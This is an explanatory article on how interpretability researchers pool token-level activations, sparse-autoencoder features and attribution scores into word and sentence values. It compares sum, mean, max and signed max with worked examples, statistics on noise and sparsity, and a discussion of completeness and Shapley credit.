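# Pooling token activations into words and sentences: sum, mean, max and signed max

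## Why models compute in tokens and explanations are given in words and sentences

Pooling combines the values that a language model computes for several tokens into one value for a longer stretch of text, such as a word or a sentence. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a separate set of numbers for each token, but people who want to interpret those numbers read words and sentences, so researchers have to choose a rule for combining them. The usual choices are the sum, the mean, the maximum and the signed max, which is the value furthest from zero with its sign kept.

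### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which developers build before they train the model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Tokenization algorithms* describes byte pair encoding as the most popular way to build one, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 all use it. It starts from single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. In Hugging Face's toy corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs", "u" and "g" merge first, then "u" and "n". Common words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. A piece need not mean anything, because the merging depends only on frequency.

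Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, print a sentence about the jazz musician Thelonious Monk as a Llama tokenizer cuts it. Six words from the middle of it come out like this:

| Word | feature | dissonances | and | angular | melodic | twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | feature | dis + son + ances | and | angular | mel + od + ic | tw + ists |
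| Count | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The word "feature" stays whole and "dissonances" is split into three pieces, so that six words make eleven tokens. A token that is only part of a word is called a subword, and its spelling can be misleading. The "son" in "dissonances", for example, is unrelated to the word "son". Feucht and colleagues also cite "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", with neither "north" nor "east" among the pieces. Capitalization also matters, since "Hawaii" takes two tokens with its capital and four without.

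How often tokenizers split words depends heavily on the language. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) measured this for two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. mBERT's tokenizer split 14.3% of English words, 30.6% of German, 67.3% of Finnish and 75.7% of Korean. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer split slightly more of the English words (16.9%) and fewer of the Finnish (53.0%). Results from English alone are therefore a poor guide to how much pooling matters in other languages.

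Tokenizers also insert special tokens that are not part of the original text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* shows the sentence "My horse is amazing" with one added at the start and another at the end. The model computes values for these tokens just as it does for "horse", so a rule for pooling over the whole input must specify whether to include them.

### One row of numbers per token

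Each layer of a language model produces a vector of *d* numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. For a text of *l* tokens, each layer therefore produces a table with *l* rows and *d* columns. Llama 2-7B, the model that Busigin and Pinter (2026) study most closely in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, has 32 layers and a width *d* of 4,096. A text of eleven tokens, like the six words above, has 45,056 numbers at one layer and about 1.4 million across all the layers. When software handles *n* texts at once, it stacks the tables into an array of shape (*n*, *l*, *d*), which is how Interpreto's *API* for concept-based methods describes the activations it returns.

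Pooling combines the rows of several tokens into one vector. For "dissonances", a researcher combines the rows for "dis", "son" and "ances" column by column, which turns three lists of 4,096 numbers into one list of 4,096. To pool a sentence, the researcher does the same with all of its rows.

The rows for a word's tokens hold different amounts of information about the word. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, carries it from earlier tokens into later ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness", and presents evidence that models assemble a representation of the whole word at its last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. The row for "appiness" may then represent the whole word while the row for "h" represents very little, and a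 rule that weights both rows equally mixes them.

### Activations, features and attribution scores

Researchers pool several sorts of value, and these differ in ways that matter for the choice of rule.

Raw activations are dense and signed, meaning that nearly all of the *d* numbers are nonzero and each can be positive or negative. Few of them mean anything to a person who looks at them directly. One way to find out what information they contain is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, while keeping the model fixed. Ács and colleagues trained probes with a single hidden layer of 50 units to predict grammatical properties, such as the case of a Finnish noun. If such a probe does well on words that weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Each word has one grammatical label, but the model produces activations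 for each subword, so the researchers had to choose a pooling method before training the probes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates activations into a longer list of numbers that are easier to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set out the reasoning behind it. On this view a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, and it packs in more concepts than it has dimensions, so a dictionary with many more entries than *d* may be able to pull them apart. In its simplest form, an SAE takes an activation *x* and computes

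*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction *x̂* towards *x* while it keeps most entries of *f* at zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The usual designs never produce a negative feature activation. They produce very few positive ones as well. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE with one list of features for two models, with 131,072 features and a sparsity setting of 200 active at a time, or about 0.15% of the list. A table of such features has one row per token, as before, but it is almost entirely zeros.

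Attribution scores concern the model's output. A score states how much one part of the input contributed to a given result, such as the label that a classifier chose. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, which describes an open-source library for explaining language models, sort the methods into two families. Perturbation-based methods change the input, for example by masking a word, and measure how the output moves. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. A common version multiplies the derivative by the input itself and adds up over the *d* coordinates of the token's input vector:

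*a*ₜ = Σⱼ *x*ₜⱼ · ∂*y*/∂*x*ₜⱼ

Here *y* is the output and *x*ₜⱼ is the *j*-th coordinate of the input vector for token *t*. The result is one number per token, positive if the token raised the output and negative if it lowered it, although some methods discard the sign. In one example from Poché and colleagues, an emotion classifier labels a sentence as joyful, and most of the attribution goes to the word "thrilled". When a model generates text, each output token is a separate prediction, so the scores form a matrix with inputs on one axis and outputs on the other.

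Activations and attribution scores can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when a rule adds them up. A word whose subwords score +0.5 and −0.5 gets a sum of zero, the same as a word whose subwords all score zero. SAE features in the usual designs are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Their zeros are more likely to cause problems, because a feature that is strongly active at one token of a long sentence and zero at the rest has a small mean.

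### Reasons for reporting larger units

Subwords make explanations harder to understand. BERT's tokenizer splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "hi" and "king", and Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) point out in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* that the last piece is unrelated to the word "king". A display that highlights "king" can therefore mislead readers even if the score is correct. Poché and colleagues likewise justify word-level reporting on the grounds that subwords and special tokens are hard to interpret.

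Human annotations are another reason. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers so that their explanations would match the parts of a post that human annotators had marked as the grounds for calling it hateful. They penalised the mismatch with

Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log(*r*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the annotators' weight on term *i* and *e*ᵢ the explanation's weight on the same term. The formula makes no sense unless both lists have the same entries, so the researchers merged token scores into word scores first.

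Their paper also contains an argument against merging subwords. In posts that mix Hindi and English, gradient-based methods often highlighted fragments inside compound words, which Qureshi and colleagues count as an advantage because a slur can sit inside a longer word. LIME, a perturbation method that they ran at word level, often missed parts of compound slurs. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a visual comparison on two example posts, but an explanation with merged subwords can't locate anything within a word.

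The problem is harder when comparing two models, because they may split the same text differently. Ács and colleagues found that mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa tokenized only 58 of 2,800 test words identically, and 51 of those were words that neither model split at all. The *t*-th row of one model's table will therefore often belong to a different piece of text from the *t*-th row of the other's. *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one feature dictionary for several models, gives the example of "1989", which one tokenizer may keep whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". Its alignment procedure walks through the token sequences of four models in parallel and widens a window on each until all the windows hold the same text. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its window. The method failed nine times, seven of them in Khmer, Hebrew and Lao, where some tokenizers cut inside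 a single written character and the windows grew past their limit before the text matched. Keeping the last token reduces several values to one, so this procedure also involves a choice about pooling.

The remaining reason is length. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in 40 sentences of 25 tokens each, and a method scores the influence of every token on every later one. That makes 499,500 scores, too many for a person to inspect. Scoring pairs of sentences instead gives only 780 scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) computes the score for each pair of sentences by averaging all the scores that link a token in one to a token in the other.

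### What the larger unit costs

That average can also hide a strong link. Two sentences of 25 tokens each have 625 links between them. If one link scores 1 and the rest score 0, the pair scores 0.0016, and a reader scanning the sentence table will probably miss it. With the maximum, the same pair scores 1, even though nothing in the model has changed.

A perturbation method can avoid the choice of pooling rule by masking a whole word or sentence and measuring the effect directly. Gradient methods ordinarily need pooling. Interpreto's *API* for attribution methods computes their scores at the tokens, then pools them by a rule that the user can set. Activations and SAE features also need pooling, because a model computes them only at tokens.

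The sum, mean, maximum and signed max of a one-token word are all the same number, so at word level in English the choice of pooling rule directly affects only a minority of words. Changing the unit may also matter little. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares subword and word-level attributions by how far the model's output moves when the highest-scored parts of the input are removed, and the two levels differ by no more than 0.03. However, the attribution methods in that comparison work by perturbation and can score a word by masking it, so the result is evidence about the size of the unit more than about any pooling rule. An average over many texts can also hold steady while the top-ranked word changes in some of them.

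The pooling rule can change which word ranks highest. Suppose the three tokens of "dissonances" score 0.2 each and the single token of "angular" scores 0.5. "Dissonances" ranks higher by the sum, at 0.6 to 0.5, but "angular" ranks higher by the mean or the maximum, at 0.5 to 0.2. A tokenizer that kept "dissonances" whole might also have changed the order. Nearly every sentence has many tokens, and the rule acts on all of them. When does the choice of rule change which words or features look important?

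## What each pooling rule keeps and discards

Much of the answer follows from the formulas alone, before anyone runs an experiment. Suppose a unit has *n* tokens, and write *x*ₜⱼ for the value of coordinate *j* at token *t*. A coordinate can be one of the *d* numbers in an activation, or one SAE feature. Attribution scores have a single coordinate. Each rule treats every coordinate separately:

- Sum: Σₜ *x*ₜⱼ
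- Mean: (1/*n*) Σₜ *x*ₜⱼ
- Max: maxₜ *x*ₜⱼ
- Signed max: *x*ₛⱼ, where *s* is the token at which |*x*ₜⱼ| is largest

The bars in the last line stand for absolute value, so −7 counts as larger than 5. Inseq (2023), a software library for attribution, calls this rule "absmax". Its code finds the position of the largest absolute value and returns the original number at that position.

The documentation page for Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints*, the component that extracts activations, illustrates signed max with two tokens of four coordinates each. The other three rules are easy to add:

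| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second token | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | −4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Mean | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Max | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed max | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The third coordinate is 1 at one token and −2 at the other, so its pooled value is positive under max and negative under sum, mean and signed max. If these were attribution scores, the software's pooling setting would determine whether a reader concluded that the word raised or lowered the output.

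Signed max returns whichever of the maximum and minimum is further from zero. This is the maximum when their sum is positive and the minimum when it is negative. In the third coordinate the sum is −1, so signed max returns the minimum.

### Rankings within a unit and between units

People who read explanations often look only at the top of a ranked list. Suppose that three features have the following values in a four-token unit:

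| Feature | Token values | Sum | Mean | Max | Signed max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, −4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| C | −7, 1, 1, 1 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −7 |

Ranked by absolute size, A comes first under sum and mean, B under max, and C under signed max. The lower ranks also differ, with C second under sum and last under max. Ranked by signed value, C is last under all four rules. A list of top features is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with both the pooling rule and the sorting method.

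These numbers are contrived, and the rules will often agree. If no value is negative and one feature is at least as active as another at every token, none of the four rules can rank the first below the second. The rules can disagree only when the features' order changes between tokens or when there are both positive and negative values.

Sum and mean rank the features in a table like this one in the same order, because the mean of each feature is its sum divided by *n*, and *n* is the same positive number for every feature in the unit. This also holds when features are ranked by absolute size. So both rules give the same list of the most active features in a given sentence.

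Sum and mean can rank units of different lengths differently. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at each token of a 4-token sentence and 0.3 at each token of a 20-token sentence. The sums are 4 and 6, so the long sentence ranks higher by sum, but the means are 1 and 0.3, so the short one ranks higher by mean. When both means are positive and the shorter unit has the larger mean, the sum reverses the order if the ratio of the lengths exceeds the ratio of the means. Here the lengths differ by a factor of 5 and the means by a factor of about 3.3. The choice between sum and mean therefore affects which sentences look most relevant to a feature, although it doesn't affect which features look most relevant to a sentence.

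Sentence length can also affect feature rankings when pooled values are averaged over a corpus. Sum and mean are equivalent for a single unit, but they can rank features differently across a corpus. Suppose a corpus has two sentences, one with 2 tokens and one with 10. Feature D is 1 at both tokens of the short sentence and 0 elsewhere, while feature E is 0.5 at every token of the long sentence and 0 elsewhere. With sums, the corpus averages are 1 for D and 2.5 for E. With means, they are 0.5 for D and 0.25 for E, which reverses the order.

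### Order and repetition

All four rules ignore the order of the tokens, though Interpreto also offers order-dependent rules that keep only the first or the last token. The result of each of the four depends only on which values occur and how many times, a collection that mathematicians call a multiset. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out which multisets each rule can tell apart. A graph neural network pools values from the neighbours of each node in a network, and the mathematics is the same for the tokens of a word.

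The sum can preserve the whole multiset, the mean preserves only the proportions, and the maximum preserves only the set of distinct values. Suppose there is one red item and one green item. Adding a second red item changes the proportions but not the set, so the mean changes and the maximum doesn't. Doubling the original pair to two red and two green items changes neither the proportions nor the set, so only the sum changes.

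The claim about the sum depends on the network first passing each item through a suitable function. One such function gives each distinct value its own position in a vector, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so that adding the vectors counts how often each value occurs. Researchers who pool raw activations skip this step, and a raw sum can't distinguish the values 1 and 3 from 2 and 2, or from −6 and 10. The ranking of sum above mean above max in Xu and colleagues therefore doesn't justify preferring the sum for raw activations or scores.

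Experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much can depend on counts. On two datasets of Reddit graphs, they gave every node the same starting value, so the networks could use only the graph's structure. Networks that pooled neighbours by the mean got 50.0% right on the dataset with two classes and 20.0% on the one with five, the same as guessing. Networks that used the sum got 92.4% and 57.5%. On the other seven datasets the gap was under six percentage points, and on one the mean did better. Xu and colleagues note that the mean distinguishes as much as the sum when values are diverse and rarely repeat. This roughly describes raw activations, since two tokens in different contexts hardly ever produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers.

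Some loss is unavoidable with any rule. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) proves that it takes at least *n* continuous pooling rules to tell apart all multisets of *n* real numbers. A 25-token sentence would therefore need 25 pooled values per coordinate, which leaves no reason to pool. Signed max is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it also loses information, since it gives 5 for both (5, 1) and (5, 2). To reduce the loss, the paper combines the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. Someone with room for two numbers per unit could report the maximum and minimum, from which a reader can recover signed max.

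### Positive and negative values

Sum and mean let values of opposite sign cancel. The absolute value of a sum can never exceed the sum of the absolute values, and the two are equal only when all nonzero values have the same sign. Dividing the first by the second measures how much has survived:

|Σₜ *x*ₜⱼ| / Σₜ |*x*ₜⱼ|

For feature A in the ranking example the ratio is 8/8, or 1. For C it is 4/10, and for B it is only 1/9, which means eight ninths of B's activity disappears. The ratio is the same for the mean, because *n* drops out. It takes almost no compute, and reporting it would let readers see when a small pooled value hides large ones.

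Cancellation is correct when token scores add up to the change in the output that they explain, a property known as completeness. Scores of +5 and −4 then total +1 for the two tokens together. Cancellation is harder to defend when the question is whether a feature was involved at all.

The maximum avoids cancellation but loses negative values. Feature C, with values of −7, 1, 1 and 1, has a maximum of 1, which would not change if the −7 were −700. When every value is negative, the maximum is the one closest to zero, so a unit with scores of −5 and −0.1 gets −0.1, and the strongest token does not affect the result.

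Max also depends on which direction counts as positive, which is often a matter of convention. For example, a hate speech classifier might have a single output that is positive for hateful text and negative for harmless text. A word whose four tokens score −7, 1, 1 and 1 gets a max of 1 and looks like weak evidence of hatefulness, although its scores add up to −4. Under the opposite convention, the scores would be 7, −1, −1 and −1, so the word would get a max of 7 and might rank first among the words. Reversing the convention changes only the sign of the sum, mean and signed max.

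Signed max avoids both problems but can change abruptly. Suppose a word has two tokens with the values 5 and −4.99, so its signed max is 5. If the second value moves to −5.01, signed max becomes −5.01. A change of 0.02 at one token has moved the pooled value by 10.01, while the sum went from 0.01 to −0.01 and the maximum stayed at 5. If the two values have equal magnitude and opposite signs, the definition doesn't determine the result, and software needs a convention, such as taking the earlier token.

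If every token value changes by at most ε, the mean and the maximum each change by at most ε, and the sum of *n* tokens by at most *n*ε. Signed max has no such limit, because its sign can flip when the largest positive and negative values are nearly equal in size. Its absolute size still changes by at most ε, since it is the maximum of the absolute values, so a ranking by absolute size is no more fragile under signed max than under max. A flip does change the word's colour in a display that uses red for positive and blue for negative. It also distorts averages over many texts. For example, a word with a signed max of about +5 in half of the texts and −5 in the other half averages to about zero.

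When values are never negative, as with the features of the usual SAE designs, max and signed max return the same number because each value equals its absolute value. Sum and mean also rank features the same way within a single word or sentence. That leaves two distinct rankings, which differ in how they treat persistence. A feature with the value 1 at ten tokens has a sum of 10 and a max of 1, while a feature with the value 8 at one token and 0 elsewhere has a sum and a max of 8. The persistent feature therefore ranks higher by sum, and the brief one ranks higher by max.

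If each feature is active at no more than one token of the unit, sum and max pooling give the same result, because the sum of one positive number and several zeros is that number. This can easily happen in a word of two or three tokens but is much less likely in a long sentence or a document.

### Length

Sentences vary in length far more than words do, so a pooling rule that responds to length can favour long sentences just because they are long. For example, suppose the value at each token is pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent values add, so the sum of *n* values has variance *n* and standard deviation √*n*. The mean is the sum divided by *n*, so its standard deviation is 1/√*n*.

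The expected maximum takes more work. Any of the *n* tokens may hold the largest value *x*, and the other *n* − 1 values must then all be below it, which gives

E[max] = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. The blog post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives twice this integral as the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws, and points out that beyond *n* = 5 it generally requires numerical integration. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 draws. They supply the fourth column of this table, and a similar integral gives the fifth:

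| Tokens | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the mean | Expected max | Expected absolute size of signed max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

If the activations are pure noise, the maximum over a 100-token sentence is on average about one standard deviation higher than the maximum over a 10-token sentence. Signed max is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero, but its absolute value grows with sentence length in the same way.

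The expected maximum grows more slowly as the number of tokens increases. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) reports that (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ closely approximates it for 2 to 100 million draws. At 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 3.24. The better-known expression √(2 ln *n*) is an upper bound that only becomes accurate for very large *n*. For 10 tokens it gives 2.15 instead of the true 1.54, so it is of little use for words and sentences.

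Whether this makes max a bad choice depends on the signal. Max is good for detecting a strong value at a single token, while sum and mean are good for detecting a weak tendency across many. Suppose one token out of 100 has the value 5 and the rest are independent standard normal noise. The token shifts the sum by 5, which is undetectable because noise alone gives the sum a standard deviation of about 10. But the token stands out clearly in the max, since noise alone would reach only about 2.5. Suppose instead that all 100 values are noise shifted upwards by 0.5. The sum rises by 50, five times its standard deviation, while the expected max rises only from 2.51 to 3.01, little more than its standard deviation of about 0.43.

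Real token values aren't independent, because attention gives neighbouring tokens a shared context. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) instead of *n*. With 100 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 10 to 33 and that of the mean from 0.10 to 0.33, while the expected max falls slightly, to 2.38. Averaging over a long text therefore removes less noise than it would if the tokens were independent.

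### Features that are rarely active

Normal noise is a poor model of SAE features, which are zero almost everywhere. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, analysed features that are either present or absent at each position. They worked on images, but they point out that the analysis also applies to text. If a feature is active at any one token with probability α, independently of the others, its mean over *n* tokens has an expected value of α and a variance of α(1 − α)/*n*. The maximum is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of at least one occurrence:

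1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens has about a 2% chance of occurring in a 20-token sentence, a 63% chance in a 1,000-token document, and a more than 99% chance in a 5,000-token document. The expected mean is 0.001 in all three cases. A researcher who max-pools whole documents and lists the features present will find this feature in most long documents and few short ones, even if it is unrelated to the documents' subject.

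Pooling also makes a sparse vector denser. If 200 of 131,072 features are active at each token, as in the crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained, a 20-token sentence can have up to 4,000 features with a nonzero pooled value. If tokens activated features independently, the expected number would be about 3,940. Tokens in a real sentence share features, so the actual number is lower. When activations are never negative, the number is the same under all four rules, because each returns zero only for features that are zero at every token.

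The growth of max with length can also help, by making rare features easier to use. Boureau and colleagues measured how well a pooled feature separates two classes of input by dividing the distance between the class averages by the sum of the two standard deviations, so a higher number means less overlap. For a feature that is active on 1% of tokens in texts about some subject and 0.01% of tokens in other texts, the separation at 300 tokens is about 2.4 for max and 1.6 for the mean. At that length, nearly all the texts about the subject contain the feature and hardly any of the others do.

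If the feature is active on 0.5% of tokens in the other texts, max loses its advantage. The gap between the two classes' average max values peaks at about 138 tokens, and even there the separation is 0.27 for max and 0.35 for the mean. By 1,000 tokens, almost every text of either class contains the feature, so max is nearly useless, while the mean keeps improving with length. Max therefore suits features that are rare and much more frequent in one class than in the other, and only up to a text length that depends on how rare they are.

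Boureau and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false for images, where nearby features are strongly correlated. The same is true of text. When a feature's occurrences cluster, it is likely to appear in fewer documents than the formula implies, so 63% is probably too high for most real features.

The strength of an active feature also varies, and its maximum grows more with the number of tokens than the normal model suggests. If the values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected maximum over *n* tokens is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is 2.93 for 10 tokens and 5.19 for 100. Boureau and colleagues consider the exponential a better model of sparse codes than the normal distribution, and a mixture of exponential values and many exact zeros better still.

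Mean and max are the two ends of a range, and the best rule for a task may lie between them. One family of intermediate rules that Boureau and colleagues describe is

(1/β) ln[(1/*n*) Σₜ exp(β*x*ₜ)]

which approaches the mean as β goes to 0 and the maximum as β grows. For feature A in the ranking example, with the value 2 at all four tokens, the result is 2 whatever β is. For feature B, with values of 5, −4, 0 and 0, it is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 3.63 at β = 1. Somewhere between those settings B overtakes A.

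In image experiments with a dictionary of 256 features, mean pooling was more accurate than max pooling at recognising scenes (69.8% against 63.5%) and objects (32.4% against 31.7%). Applying the formula 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ to the mean α, with *n* set to 256 regardless of how many positions the image had, raised accuracy to 72.6% for scenes and 42.0% for objects. These results come from small linear classifiers on photographs, so they are only weak evidence about language models, but they show that a comparison between mean and max can leave out the best option.

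### Linear maps and the choice of coordinates

A linear map multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix *W*. Rotating the coordinate axes is one example, and so is scoring an activation with a linear probe. Sum and mean commute with such maps, which means that the order of the two steps makes no difference:

Σₜ *Wx*ₜ = *W* Σₜ *x*ₜ

Dividing both sides by *n* gives the same result for the mean. Many probes also add a constant *b* to each score. Probing each token and averaging the scores still gives the same result as probing the mean activation, since both equal *W* times the mean activation plus *b*. With the sum, the results differ because probing each token and adding the scores contributes *nb* to the total, while probing the summed activation contributes only *b*.

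With max pooling, the result can depend on whether pooling happens before or after the probe. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a probe adds the two coordinates. Each token scores 1, so the maximum score is 1. Pooling the activations first gives (1, 1), which scores 2. lmprobe's *Pooling* documentation describes a setting that lets users pool either activations before the probe or scores after it. The order makes no difference for the mean with a linear probe, but it can matter for the mean with an SAE encoder, because the encoder's ReLU is nonlinear.

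Max gives (1, 1), an activation that neither token had. Sum and mean also give activations that neither token had, (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). But the mean vector still shows the tokens' average along any direction, and the sum vector shows their total. The max vector shows their maximum only along the original axes. Along the diagonal it gives 2 where both tokens gave 1, so a probe could detect a combination of properties that no token had. Signed max mixes tokens in the same way. In Interpreto's example, its first three coordinates come from the second token and its fourth from the first.

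The result of max also depends on the axes. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. The two tokens become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and their maximum is (0.71, 0.71). Translated back into the original coordinates, that is (1, 0), the first token, whereas taking the max in the original coordinates gives (1, 1). Signed max has a further problem in the rotated system, because the second coordinates, 0.71 and −0.71, tie in absolute value. The sum translates back to (1, 1) whichever axes are used.

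Signed max is also sensitive to the position of zero. Researchers sometimes centre activations by subtracting each coordinate's average over a corpus. Subtracting a constant from every token lowers the sum by *n* times that constant and the mean and maximum by the constant itself, so two units of equal length keep the same order under each of these rules. With signed max, the subtraction can change the sign of the result. The values 5 and −4 have a signed max of 5, but subtracting 1 from each gives 4 and −5, which have a signed max of −5. This matters little for attribution scores, where zero means that a token had no effect. Zero often has no such meaning for raw activations, so the sign of their signed max may depend on whether anyone centred the data.

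## What the score of a word or sentence should equal

The definitions of some quantities determine what a word's value must be, so a researcher can check a pooling rule against that value. This is partly true of attribution scores, which account for a change of known size in the model's output.

### Scores that add up to a total

Integrated gradients is a gradient method built around this idea. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input *x* with a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of information. For text they recommend a baseline in which every number in the token vectors is zero. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way, so that coordinate *i* receives

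(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *F* is the model's output. The scores of all coordinates add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), as completeness requires. Software approximates the integral in steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

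A token's score is the sum over its *d* coordinates. Summing the scores of a word's tokens only regroups the same terms, so the total stays the same as long as every token belongs to exactly one word. Suppose the output is 0.8 higher for a text consisting of "dissonances" and "angular" than for the baseline. The three pieces of "dissonances" score 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and "angular" scores 0.4.

| Rule | "dissonances" | "angular" | Total |
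|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Max | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Signed max | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only the sum always accounts for the whole change. The other rules match it only by coincidence, for instance when the remaining tokens of a word cancel out.

The total includes the scores of special tokens, so if a display hides those tokens, the word scores it shows may not add up to the total. In a translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues used the same start and end markers in the baseline as in the input. The factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is then zero for those markers, so their scores are zero and hiding them does not change the sum.

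If a method lacks completeness, meaning its token scores don't add up to the change in the output, summing them into word or sentence scores won't fix that. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though the output has changed by 1 from its value at *x* = 0.

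Taking absolute values also stops the scores from adding up to the total that the model's output requires. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) compares language models by the topics that matter to their predictions. It sums token scores into word scores, takes their absolute values, and then combines the scores of the words in each topic. If a restaurant review contains "tasty" at +0.6 and "bland" at −0.5, and both words belong only to a food topic, the topic gets 1.1. The paper also describes a variant that adds the signed scores within each text first, which gives 0.1. With this variant, the topic scores of a single text still add up to the required total.

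### The same total, divided differently

Completeness doesn't determine how much credit each part of the input gets. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of the increase to the first number, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. Both methods are complete, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice among methods of its kind, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead derive the method from other sets of axioms.

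Pooling adds its own difficulty, as the Shapley value shows. To compute it, a researcher adds the parts of the input (the "players") one at a time, records how much each one raises the output, and averages over every possible order. Suppose one word consists of subwords *a* and *b*, a second word is the single token *c*, and the output is 1 only if all three are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever token is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each token is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Summing then gives the split word 2/3 and *c* 1/3, even though the output requires both words.

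If the words are the players instead, there are only two orders. Each word is last in one of them, so each gets 1/2. The scores add up to 1 in both calculations, but the first makes the split word twice as important as *c*, although both words are equally necessary for the output. If the word had been split into three pieces, it would have received 3/4 in the first calculation. Integrated gradients also gives each number 1/3 when the output is the product of three numbers that each go from 0 to 1, and 1/2 when it is the product of two.

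Summing doesn't always favour the split word:

| The output is 1 if | *a* | *b* | *c* | Split word, summed | Split word as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three are present | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| at least one of the three is present | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| *c* and at least one of *a* and *b* are present | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| *a* and *b* are both present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
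| at least one of *a* and *b* is present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the two subwords can replace each other but nothing can replace *c*, so summing understates the split word's score. In the last two rows, *c* is irrelevant and the two calculations give the same result.

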